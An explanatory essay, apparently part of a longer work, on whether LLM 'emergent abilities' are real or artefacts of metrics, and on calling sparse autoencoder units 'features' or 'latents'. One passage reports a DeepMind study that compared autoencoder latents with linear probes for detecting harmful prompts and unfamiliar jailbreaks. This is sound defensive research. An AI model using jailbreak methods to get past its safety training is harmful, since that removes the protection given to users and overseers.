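Large language models are neural networks that learn to predict the next piece of a text. Their emergent abilities are skills that small models lack and larger ones have. In 2022 a group based mostly at Google noticed that some benchmark scores stayed near chance as models grew and then rose steeply. They called the abilities behind these scores "emergent", a word with a long history in physics. A score measures only performance on a task, much as the IAT measures only sorting times. The name can also suggest that the ability appeared suddenly and that the model reorganised itself internally to produce it. Most of the argument since then has been about whether the abilities appear suddenly.

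### Scores against scale

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, gathered published results from several families of models and plotted accuracy against the amount of computation used to train each model and against its number of parameters, the adjustable values it learns. They defined an ability as emergent if smaller models don't have it and larger ones do, and concluded that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models. On the plots, performance stays near chance up to some threshold and then rises well above chance. Wei and colleagues called this a phase transition, the physicists' term for changes such as freezing. Their one-sentence definition doesn't require a sudden change, so an ability that grew slowly from nothing would also qualify.

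The best-known example is three-digit addition. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci's survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), gives the accuracy of the GPT-3 models that OpenAI described in 2020 as 1 per cent at 6 billion parameters, 8 per cent at 13 billion and 80 per cent at 175 billion. Wei and colleagues list 13 billion parameters as the size at which the ability emerges, although the model of that size still gets 92 per cent of its sums wrong. The largest model is about thirteen times the size of that one, and with no model in between, the figures cannot show whether accuracy jumped at some size or rose steadily.

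Wei and colleagues wrote that the model size at which an ability appears is not fixed. On 14 tasks, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM model scored above chance where two models more than twice its size had not, possibly because it had better training data. At first, fine-tuning models to follow instructions helped only those with at least 68 billion parameters, but other researchers soon got similar behaviour from a model with 11 billion, and then from one with 1.3 billion.

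The idea of emergence was useful in practice because it suggested that a failed task might need only a larger model. GPT-3 had done no better than chance at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the architecture was the cause and proposed trying a different one. PaLM later beat chance with much the same architecture at 540 billion parameters. By the same reasoning, people concerned with safety feared that a dangerous ability might also arrive without warning.

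### What physicists mean by emergence

Wei and colleagues adapted their general idea of emergence from Jacob Steinhardt, who with Lipton had earlier criticised suggestive definitions. The idea goes back to "More Is Different", a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson. Anderson argued that large collections of particles have new properties that nobody can work out by extrapolating from a few particles, so each level of complexity needs its own research.

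Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, think that machine-learning researchers have lost the main point of emergence. (Mitchell is the computer scientist who criticised the names of benchmarks in 2021.) They call a property emergent when a new, simpler, higher-level description of the system is enough to predict what the system does. Describing water molecule by molecule requires the position and momentum of every molecule, but fluid dynamics can predict the flow from a few bulk quantities, such as mass and pressure. Emergent properties don't have to appear abruptly. Some do appear in a phase transition, but Krakauer and colleagues treat this as one possible sign of emergence among several.

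Researchers cannot tell from an accuracy curve alone whether an ability is emergent in this older sense. A computer program may do nothing useful until someone writes its last loop and then work perfectly, but nobody would call that emergence. An ability could also be emergent even if it improved smoothly, provided the model formed a compact internal scheme for the task. To show that it had, a researcher would have to find a few internal variables that explain the ability and predict the model's behaviour without reference to its individual weights.

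A possible example is OthelloGPT, a network trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, which formed an internal representation of the board. This result did not depend on scale. Even here the evidence is mixed, because a later study described the representation as a large "bag of heuristics", which would make it much less of a simplification.

Krakauer and colleagues also ask for stronger evidence of emergence in trained systems than in physical ones. Water molecules follow simple rules that nobody adjusted to produce a fluid, whereas training adjusts every weight in a language model to fit text that already contains a great deal of knowledge. An impressive ability may therefore reflect knowledge that was already in the training text.

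The philosopher Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, defends the name on broader grounds. He argues that abilities arise from the nonlinear cooperation of many simple units and belong to the network as a whole, and that people arguing over metrics miss this. But one of his examples is a network that has learned to recognise cats. If that ability is emergent, so is nearly everything a neural network learns, and the word no longer distinguishes the tasks on which scores jumped.

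### How a metric can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose that a correct answer consists of five tokens, the chunks of text that a model produces one after another, and that the model gets each token right with probability p. An exact-match metric gives credit only if all five are right. If errors are independent, this happens with probability p⁵:

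| Chance of getting each token right (p) | Exact-match score (p⁵) | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.08 | 2.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.17 | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.33 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.5 |

The number of wrong tokens falls by the same amount at each step, while the exact-match score starts near zero and then shoots up.

Schaeffer and colleagues link this to model size through the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. For a single token the loss is −log p, and average loss falls smoothly as models grow. If it falls as a power of the number of parameters N, with constants c and α (α is negative), then for an answer of k tokens:

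loss = (N/c)^α, p = e^(−loss), exact match ≈ p^k

They admit that errors are not really independent, but the resulting curves look much like the published ones.

The addition figures are compatible with this account. If each sum had three tokens, accuracies of 1, 8 and 80 per cent would correspond to per-token probabilities of about 0.22, 0.43 and 0.93. Relative to the logarithm of model size, the per-token probability rises more slowly between 13 and 175 billion parameters than between 6 and 13 billion, so it doesn't jump. This calculation assumes independence between tokens, as Schaeffer and colleagues do, so it cannot confirm their theory, but it does mean that the three accuracy figures are poor evidence against it.

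A small test can make the effect look stronger. At p = 0.2, a model gets a five-token answer completely right about once in 3,000 attempts. A benchmark with a few hundred questions will usually give it a score of zero, even though it gets about one token in five right.

To test the argument, Schaeffer and colleagues asked four GPT-3 models to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. Exact-match accuracy on the longer answers rose sharply with model size. When they rescored the same answers by how many tokens would have to change to make them correct, the improvement was smooth. They then generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model beat chance on exact match.

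They also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks. At most 5 of its 39 preferred metrics showed signs of emergent abilities. In a list that Wei had annotated by hand, more than 92 per cent of the cases appeared under just two metrics, exact match and a multiple-choice grade that gives full marks if the model ranks the correct option highest and nothing otherwise. About 220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 model families also give tens of thousands of combinations in which a jump could appear by chance.

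These figures have weaknesses. The 92 per cent is less striking if most BIG-Bench scores use those two metrics anyway. The search across 39 metrics also used a strict cut-off, counting a case only if the gap between the best and worst scores was more than 100 times the typical step between neighbouring models. Berti and colleagues calculate that for four models scoring 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent, this ratio would be only 8.5, though most people would call that a jump.

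In a more direct demonstration, Schaeffer and colleagues trained small networks to reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they counted a photograph as reconstructed only if its error was below a chosen cut-off, the networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. This shows that a metric can create a jump, but not how many of the published jumps arose that way. They say that language models may still have emergent abilities.

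One reply is that exact match is the right metric for arithmetic. Wei argues in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* that only the correct answer matters. Berti and colleagues make the same point with the sum 4237 + 5487 = 9724. An answer of 2724 has only one wrong digit but is off by 7,000. They also note that in the experiment with extra questions, accuracy still climbs from below 10 per cent to nearly 100, though the plot's logarithmic axis hides this.

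Both sides have a point, because they want the score for different purposes. Someone who needs correct sums cares about exact match, and for them a model may well go from useless to useful over a fairly small range of sizes. Someone who wants to forecast that change should track the per-token probability. But the computer scientist Tianshi Li told Quanta Magazine that the critique doesn't explain how to predict which metrics will show a jump or when, so in that sense the abilities remain unpredictable.

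Another reply is that some jumps persist when the metric gives partial credit. Berti and colleagues cite four such tasks, including translation from French to English. Translation is weaker evidence because its usual score, BLEU, rewards matching runs of up to four words. Schaeffer and colleagues show in simulations that BLEU also changes sharply when the error rate changes slightly.

### Thresholds and sharp changes that remain

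Better evidence came from experiments that plotted benchmark scores against a model's loss instead of its size. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested them on 12 benchmarks at regular points during training. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. Scores on eight benchmarks improved from the start, but scores on the other four, which consist of exam questions and mathematical word problems in English and Chinese, stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2.

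Du and colleagues checked whether the metric was responsible for the threshold by rescoring the two sets of exam questions with the probability that the model gave to the correct option. This score is continuous, but the threshold remained. They also tried the Brier score, the continuous measure that Schaeffer and colleagues had used to make jumps disappear in Google's LaMDA models. It adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the true values (1 for the correct option, 0 for the others), so lower is better. A model that gives one wrong option a probability of 1 scores 1² + 1² = 2, while a model that gives each of four options a probability of 0.25 scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. A model can therefore improve from 2 to 0.75 just by spreading its probability evenly. In Du's experiment, the Brier score improved before the threshold but was still no better than uniform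 guessing. A smooth Brier curve is thus weak evidence that an ability is growing smoothly.

These results support only part of the original claim. Anyone extrapolating from models with a loss above 2.2 would see flat scores and fail to predict the improvement. But past that threshold, scores climb gradually rather than jump. The 2.2 figure applies only to models trained on the same text, split into tokens the same way. Du and colleagues proposed a new definition, in which an ability is emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. This definition keeps the word "emergent" but no longer depends on model size, since a small model can reach a low loss by training for longer.

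Chance differences between training runs could also explain the jump. Berti and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which Zhao and colleagues trained 200 to 250 small networks at each size on counting and addition, changing only the random seed, which sets details such as the starting weights. Near the critical size, the runs fell into two groups, those that learned the task and those that failed. Suppose that failed runs score 5 per cent and successful ones 90 per cent, and that larger networks succeed more often. The average over many runs then rises gradually with size, but a curve with one run per size will probably jump. In a related experiment, Zhao and colleagues partly reset two language models and trained each again 80 times, and the two groups remained distinct under a continuous metric. If large models behave in the same way, the single 13-billion-parameter model in the addition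 example may have failed by chance. Training hundreds of large models to find out would be too expensive.

Sharp changes also occur within single training runs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a score for how much a model benefits from earlier text, which subtracts its loss on the 50th token of a passage from its loss on the 500th. The score is continuous, but it changes abruptly during training, while the overall loss curve shows only a small bump. A smooth average can hide such changes because a model learns different things at different times. Some researchers also track stages of training with the learning coefficient.

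These results show that learning can be abrupt during training, but the 2022 claim compared finished models of different sizes. Experiments on model size are less common. According to Berti and colleagues, Gu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text and found a sharp threshold, both in model size and in the share of biographies, below which models memorised almost nothing. The threshold appeared in the loss as well as in accuracy.

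A model's behaviour can change sharply even when its internals change gradually. Barez and colleagues describe controlled experiments in which many components improved gradually but their combined effect was abrupt. In another well-studied case, small networks that first memorise sums in modular arithmetic slowly build a general method, and their accuracy on new sums jumps only when that method takes over.

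By late 2026 researchers broadly agreed that large models can do things that smaller ones cannot, and that all-or-nothing metrics and small tests created or exaggerated some of the reported jumps. Barez and colleagues conclude that metrics do not explain all of the jumps, but they regard it as an open question which jumps in behaviour reflect real changes in a model's internal mechanisms. It is also unclear how many of the 137 abilities on Wei's list would still show a jump if researchers used a continuous score and averaged it over many training runs. Researchers also disagree about whether "emergent" should require an internal mechanism.

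### Did the name steer the research?

The evidence that the name steered research starts with how people used the word. Krakauer and colleagues report that most of the roughly 100 papers in Berti's survey equate emergence with a discontinuous change. Berti and colleagues observe that Wei and Schaeffer argued entirely from benchmark curves, and that no one has tested most of Wei's 137 abilities for an internal mechanism. However, Berti and colleagues found papers for their main section by searching for the phrase "emergent abilities", which would tend to miss people who studied the same changes under another name.

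Some researchers clearly looked for phase transitions because of the 2022 paper. In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) begin with Wei's account and ask whether such transitions also occur in small models. They trained a model with only 3.6 million parameters on Shakespeare and found a transition in statistics about the words it produced, but not in its loss curve. Because they chose those statistics to reveal a transition, the result is open to a version of Schaeffer's objection. They used continuous measures because of that objection, so both the name and the critique influenced their experiment.

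The focus on jumps did not begin with the word "emergent". The BIG-Bench researchers called the same pattern "breakthrough" behaviour and had a score for "breakthroughness", and Wei and colleagues drew on their results. Because the two groups used different names for one phenomenon at about the same time, comparing them comes close to separating the effect of the name from that of the theory. Both groups concentrated on sudden improvement, and both noticed that the metric might be responsible. The comparison is imperfect because Wei belonged to both groups and "breakthrough" also implies suddenness, but it suggests that the shape of the curves attracted attention before the word from physics did.

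Researchers were slow to look for internal descriptions largely because they lacked the tools and access. Google and DeepMind did not let outsiders query several of the models with reported jumps, let alone examine their weights. Methods for extracting interpretable units from models with billions of parameters arrived only around 2024. Researchers were already studying sudden changes inside smaller networks in 2022, but mostly as a separate line of work. The name "emergent abilities" may have helped keep the two lines of work separate by making a benchmark curve look like enough evidence of emergence.

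The metric hypothesis, by contrast, got an early test. Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact match could hide gradual progress, and had found that loss improved on six tasks while the usual scores stayed flat. They thought this explanation was incomplete because jumps also occurred on multiple-choice tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues posted their critique on 28 April 2023, ten months after the original paper, and it won an outstanding-paper award that December at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Also in 2023, Sheng Lu and colleagues tested whether the abilities came from learning from worked examples in the prompt. Without such examples, they found emergent abilities on only 2 of 22 tasks.

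Internal covariate shift did not get a comparable test for three years. One difference is that Ioffe and Szegedy never specified how to measure the shift, whereas Wei and colleagues gave a definition that others could check against published scores. In this respect "emergent" resembles "heat capacity", which Irvine's followers took literally enough to produce a number that could be shown to be wrong. The bold name probably also encouraged earlier testing, since a claim that models acquire abilities unpredictably attracts more critics than a description of the shape of some curves. But the name led those critics to focus mainly on whether the abilities appeared suddenly, which matters little to emergence in Anderson's sense.

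Some later uses of "emergent" conflict with the original description. Berti and colleagues report that Sun and Wang (2025) analysed several thousand models on twelve benchmarks, found no sharp transitions, and called the pattern "gradual emergent abilities". Pooling models with different training data could blur real thresholds, so this result doesn't rule out jumps within a single model family. The older usage persists. *Emergence* (2025), a review that ranges from physics to sociology, gives a "rapid onset of ability" as its language-model example, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still defines emergent abilities as appearing suddenly, then describes the dispute. Barez and colleagues use the related term "phase transition" more loosely, for any qualitative shift in behaviour or internal representations, whether or not it is abrupt.

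## Features: naming the units of a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers use to break up a language model's internal activity into parts they can interpret. Each part corresponds to a direction in the space of the model's activations, and researchers usually call it a "feature". The name suggests that the model itself uses that part, for instance to represent the Golden Gate Bridge. But the autoencoder is trained only to rebuild the activations accurately from a few parts at a time. Since 2024 some researchers have called the autoencoder's units "latents" and kept "feature" for whatever the model represents. The difference matters to anyone looking for the compact internal schemes that would make an ability emergent in the physicists' sense, because the latents may reflect the autoencoder more than the model.

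### What a latent is

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers for every token. A layer with 512 neurons produces 512 numbers, which define a point in a 512-dimensional space. Many neurons do not stand for a single thing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

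One possible explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own direction and letting the directions overlap. Suppose three properties share two neurons, with directions 120 degrees apart. If only the first property is present, at strength 1, the activation measures 1 along its own direction and −0.5 along each of the others, and the network can ignore negative values. If the first two are present together at that strength, each measures only 0.5, because each subtracts 0.5 from the other. Superposition therefore works well only when few properties are present at once. That is plausible for text, since most passages have nothing to do with Korean or legal citations.

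In symbols, the hypothesis is that an activation x is roughly a weighted sum of many directions f, with most of the weights a equal to zero:

x ≈ a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the directions and the weights from examples of x alone. It has two steps:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder turns x into a longer list z, with one entry for each latent, and the ReLU function replaces negative entries with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as x̂. Each latent has its own direction, a column of the matrix W_dec, and the decoder adds these directions up in proportion to the entries of z. Training adjusts all the weights to minimise

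‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes activity, with weight λ, so that most latents stay at zero for any given token. A newer design, TopK, drops the second term and keeps only the k largest entries of z. Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons.

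A latent is a direction together with a rule for when it is active. The training objective selects both, but it includes no term for meaning or for what the rest of the model does with the activations. Researchers interpret latents after training, usually by showing a second language model some texts that activate a latent, asking it for a description, and scoring how well the description predicts the latent's activity on other texts.

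### One word for three things

Researchers use "feature" for at least three things:

1. A property of the input, such as being in English.
2. The model's representation of that property, such as a direction in which its activations move when the text is in English.
3. A latent in a sparse autoencoder.

Bricken and colleagues went from the second meaning to the third within a few paragraphs. They supposed that a model has a "basic set" of meaningful directions, called them features, and then used the same word for the output of the encoder. They asked whether models are really composed of features or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description", and took no firm position. But the question is hard to phrase once latents are also called features. "The autoencoder found features" is trivially true if features are latents, but a bold claim if they are the model's own representations.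 A reader could take the title *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) either way. In MacCorquodale and Meehl's terms, a latent is close to an intervening variable, whereas a representation that the model uses is a hypothetical construct.

The terms for the failings of autoencoders also imply that true features exist. For example, Bricken and colleagues found one latent for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, in a small autoencoder. They found three in a larger one, for letters, digits and encoded text. The term "feature splitting" implies that these three latents are pieces of one feature, but the two autoencoders were trained separately, so the first latent did not split into the other three.

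The term "feature absorption" assumes more. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied latents that seem to detect a word's first letter in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. In one autoencoder, latent 6510 was active on most tokens that begin with S, but not on "short". Latent 1085 was active on "short" and its variants.

The sparsity penalty explains why. Every time "short" appears, "starts with S" is also true. An autoencoder could represent the word with two latents, each at strength 1, for a total penalty of 2λ. It could also point the "short" latent halfway between the two original directions and leave the "starts with S" latent at zero. If the original directions are at right angles and every direction has length 1, the combined latent gives the same reconstruction at strength √2, which reduces the penalty by almost a third, to about 1.41λ.

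Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in an artificial setting with four known features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four perfectly. When they made one feature occur only alongside another, the latent for the second, more general feature stopped responding whenever the first was present.

In the real model, Chanin and colleagues switched off latents one at a time and measured how far the model's preference for the correct letter fell. For "short", latent 1085 had by far the largest effect. The effect disappeared when they first removed the "starts with S" direction from that latent, so the information about the first letter was still there, but in a latent that a researcher would label "short". They found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in wider and sparser autoencoders.

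The word "absorption" makes sense here because there is separate evidence for the feature. The model can spell, and a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on labelled examples) finds a first-letter direction that also works on "short". For most latents, nobody has such evidence. If a latent labelled "legal language" is inactive on some contracts, other latents may have absorbed the feature on those contracts, or the model may never have grouped those texts together.

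Later theoretical work also depends on known features. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds the terms "feature shrinking" and "feature vanishing", which it defines by comparison with ground-truth features. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives splitting and absorption from the training objective and concludes that researchers need tools to separate what the autoencoder imposes from what the network contains.

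### Are the latents the model's own?

If a model has one true set of features and autoencoders recover it, two autoencoders trained on the same activations should learn the same latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders, each with about 33,000 latents, on activations from Pythia 160M, a small open language model. They used identical data in the same order and changed only the random seed.

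Latents come in no particular order, so Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm to pair the latents of two autoencoders one-to-one, maximizing the average similarity of the pairs. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner whether they compared encoders or decoders, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in both cases. Only 42 per cent of latents qualified. On the larger Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents, the figure was 30 per cent. Even with nine seeds on the small model, about 35 per cent of latents appeared in only one autoencoder.

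This is strong evidence against treating one autoencoder's latents as the list of a model's features. The unshared latents may still correspond to something in the model, since each run may recover a different part of a very long list. Some of them were easy to interpret, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The overlap rose with longer training, and it was higher among autoencoders with the older sparsity penalty than among TopK ones. Earlier studies of smaller autoencoders with the older penalty had found more than 90 per cent of latents in common.

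*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) defines an autoencoder as identifiable if independent training runs on unlimited data are certain to produce approximately the same latents, apart from their order and sign. But agreement alone would not make the latents the model's features, because two autoencoders with the same objective have the same bias, and both could absorb "starts with S" into "short".

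Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested a more precise version of the assumption. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (not divisible into smaller units). To test completeness, they added latents from a larger autoencoder to a smaller one, both trained on GPT-2 Small. A latent that improved the reconstruction captured something the smaller autoencoder had missed, while one that made it worse duplicated what was already there. Larger autoencoders had latents of both kinds. One with 1,536 latents had a latent for the phrase "make sure" that had no close match in an autoencoder half the size.

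To test whether latents are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions of the first one's 49,152 latents. It represented each direction as a combination of about four of its own 2,304 units. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into units for science, famous people, Germany and words starting with E, among others. Given only the descriptions of these units, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent for guessing.

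They attribute such compound latents to the sparsity penalty. An autoencoder can describe coloured shapes with three latents for colours and three for shapes, or with nine, one for each combination. A blue square activates two latents under the first scheme and only one under the second, so the penalty favours the nine-latent scheme in a large autoencoder even if the model represents colour and shape separately.

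The breakdown of the Einstein latent is weaker evidence than the missing latents. The second autoencoder accounted for only 55 per cent of the variation in the first one's directions, and it was trained to find sparse combinations whether or not the model uses them. The model might represent Einstein as a single unit whose direction happens to lie near those of related concepts. Either way, the level of detail depends on the autoencoder size that a researcher chose.

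### What the scores can show

The tests of seeds and sizes compare autoencoders with each other. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, instead changed the language model. They replaced the trained weights of Pythia models, which had 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with random numbers of similar magnitude, removing everything the models had learned about language. They then trained autoencoders on the randomized models' activations and scored descriptions of the latents in the usual way.

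In many settings, autoencoders trained on random networks got interpretability scores close to those for trained models, especially for the larger models. In a control experiment, a trained model received a fresh random vector for each token, so even repeated words had different vectors, and the scores fell to about chance. The scores therefore distinguish structured text from noise, but often not a trained model from an untrained one. Words differ before a model has learned anything, and a random network can preserve those differences well enough for an autoencoder to find them. Like the IAT's D score, the interpretability score is distinct from what it is supposed to measure.

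Heap and colleagues did find a difference between the latents from trained and random models. In deeper layers of the trained models, each latent tended to respond to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. Latents from random models mostly kept responding to only one or a few tokens. This suggests that training creates structure that autoencoders pick up, but the average interpretability score does not reflect it.

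Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, first tested autoencoders on artificial activations whose true features they knew. They generated 3,200 features in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others. They gave each autoencoder the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity. Four popular designs each reproduced about 71 per cent of the variation in the activations. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, nearly all among the most common, while the TopK design recovered 43 per cent. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent, while another design recovered 3 features out of 3,200. Good reconstruction therefore does not show that an autoencoder has found the right directions, though the design makes a large difference to how many it finds.

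They then trained autoencoders on real activations while keeping parts of them random. These did almost as well as ordinary ones, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of editing the model's knowledge. But in the version that scored 0.87 on interpretability, each direction could move away from its random starting point as long as the cosine between the two stayed at 0.8 or more. A direction can meet that limit and still have a cosine of 0.6 with a learned direction at right angles to the starting point, which leaves a lot of room for learning. The result is therefore better evidence against the scores than against the latents. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) similarly notes that the theoretical failures hold in specified models and need not occur in every trained autoencoder.

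A latent with a high interpretability score can also have gaps like the one at "short". In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had a language model write new texts similar to those that activate a latent, then checked whether the new texts activated it too. Of 1,347 latents with interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new texts. That is only 6 per cent, but Tian and colleagues had already excluded most of the autoencoder's latents because they activated too rarely or did not activate reliably on shortened versions of their own examples. Average sensitivity also fell as autoencoders got wider.

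### The comparison with simple probes

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested autoencoders on the practical task of detecting prompts from users who want help doing harm. Some prompts contained jailbreaks, text designed to get past a model's safety training. The team kept some jailbreaks out of the training data to test whether detectors worked on unfamiliar ones. They expected latents to do well on this test. If harmful intent is a combination of a few basic concepts, and latents capture those concepts, then a detector built from a few latents should not rely on accidental patterns in the training data.

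The opposite happened. An ordinary linear probe on the model's activations scored above 0.999 on the new jailbreaks, where the score is the chance that a random harmful prompt ranks above a random harmless one. No single latent could even fit the training data. A combination of about 20 latents fitted it but did clearly worse than the probe on the new prompts. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations also did worse than one on the originals, so the reconstruction had lost some relevant information. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports a similar result from another group, whose latent-based probes did not consistently beat simpler methods under difficult conditions.

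Smith and colleagues scaled back their basic research on sparse autoencoders, citing these results and several failures elsewhere. They thought it clear that current latents are far from a canonical set of true concepts, and were unsure whether such concepts exist. But latents helped them find a flaw in their data. One latent responded to question marks, and it separated harmless from harmful prompts because only the harmless set contained questions.

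The interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that the experiment does not test whether latents decompose a model's activations correctly. Even a perfect set of latents might not produce detectors that generalise better than a probe, since a probe is trained specifically for detection and can use every direction at once. This seems right, because a model may have no single representation that matches what the people who labelled the prompts meant by harmful intent. The comparison is therefore good evidence about whether latents are useful for detection, but only indirect evidence about whether they are features.

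### The case for the old name

Many latents are easy to interpret and have the effects that their descriptions suggest. The best-known example is a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge that Anthropic researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. When they pushed the model's activations far enough in the latent's direction, the model talked only about the bridge and identified itself as the bridge (Grindrod 2026, *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*). Bricken and colleagues regard such effects as a partly independent check, because the autoencoder's objective does not include the effects of its directions on the model's output.

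In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) repeated the main steps with public autoencoders for Llama 3.1. They extracted interpretable latents and steered the model with them, but the steering depended heavily on the layer, the strength and the context. They also had trouble telling latents with similar themes apart.

Steering is better evidence than a description because it tests the effect of changing the model. But it does not show that a latent is one of the model's basic parts. A "blue square" latent would presumably steer a model towards blue squares even if the model represented blue and square separately. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Position*, a paper on causal claims in interpretability. They argue that training an autoencoder supports the claim that a sparse set of directions reconstructs the activations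 well, but not that this set is unique.

A defender of the name can reply that a working hypothesis needs a name too. Someone who thought of latents only as columns of a matrix would have had little reason to compare autoencoders trained from different seeds or to notice that "short" was missing, just as nobody would have looked for rival interpretations of Cronbach and Meehl's "test X". This is a good reason to use the word "feature" for what researchers hope to find, but a weaker reason to use it for whatever the autoencoder returns.

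### Features that are not single directions

Some features may not be single directions, in which case a list of latents would be the wrong way to describe them. The days of the week are a standard example. Leask and colleagues cite work by Engels and others in which a group of GPT-2 latents together reconstructed the weekday names as a cycle. A circle needs two dimensions, and moving forward a day is a rotation around it, so the arrangement of the days matters more than any one direction.

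An autoencoder can cover a circle with several latents, but the shape does not determine where to put them. Paulo and Belrose suggest that autoencoders trained from different seeds might therefore divide the same curved feature differently. If so, two autoencoders could have few latents in common and still describe the same circle, and some of the disagreement between runs would be compatible with a definite representation in the model.

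Whether this counts against the term "features" depends on the definition. Bricken and colleagues defined features as directions, so a circle would have to be several features or none. Joshi and colleagues define a feature as a subspace, which can have two or more dimensions, and treat its meaning as a separate empirical question. Their definition covers the plane that contains the circle but does not describe the circle itself.

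Claims about curved features also call for caution, because a representation can look curved when researchers have chosen the wrong property to look for. Bricken and colleagues mention an earlier case in which a network seemed not to represent something as a direction, until another researcher described the property differently and found that the network did represent it that way.

### From "feature" to "latent"

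DeepMind's language-model interpretability team began to call the autoencoder's units "latents" in its report on Gemma Scope, a collection of public autoencoders released in August 2024. The team wanted to keep "feature" for properties of the input and the model's representations of them, and thought that using it for latents too was at best confusing and at worst begged the question. Having separate words lets a researcher say that a model has a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge and that a particular latent captures it well or badly. "Latent" is not entirely neutral, since it means "hidden", as it did when Black used it for heat. But in machine learning it is an ordinary word for a value in a network's hidden layer, and using it does not commit a researcher to a view on whether the language model uses that value.

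The distinction matters for latents that are active on a large share of tokens. Smith and colleagues considered these latents a nuisance because they often seem uninterpretable. They changed the sparsity penalty so that it rose steeply for latents active on more than about 10 per cent of tokens, which removed most of them and made reconstruction slightly worse. A reader of their post asked whether these latents might be parts of real multi-dimensional features. If so, the new penalty could raise interpretability scores while moving the latents further from what the model represents. The team agreed that this was plausible.

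*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) argues that frequently active latents reflect something in the model and are not accidents of training. This claim could be false only because the title uses "feature" to mean something other than "latent". If the words were synonyms, the title would be true by definition.

In their main experiment, on Gemma 2 2B, they trained an autoencoder and removed the directions of its dense latents (those active on more than 10 per cent of tokens) from the model's activations. They then trained a new autoencoder on the remaining activations. If dense latents came only from the training method, new ones should have appeared, but almost none did. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of non-dense latents, dense latents formed again.

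Sun and colleagues also identified the functions of some of these latents. Some track how far a token is from the start of a sentence or paragraph. One pair closely tracks the uncertainty of the model's next-token prediction, and removing the pair's direction reduces that uncertainty.

Most of the densest latents came in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. A latent cannot have a negative value, so an autoencoder needs two of them to represent both directions along one line. It is natural to say that two latents represent one feature, but that sentence would make no sense if latents were themselves called features. The pairs also limit what the paper's title can mean. The experiment is good evidence that dense latents come from something in the activations, but it does not show that each latent matches one feature, and the pairs suggest that many do not.

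### Mixed usage and early tests

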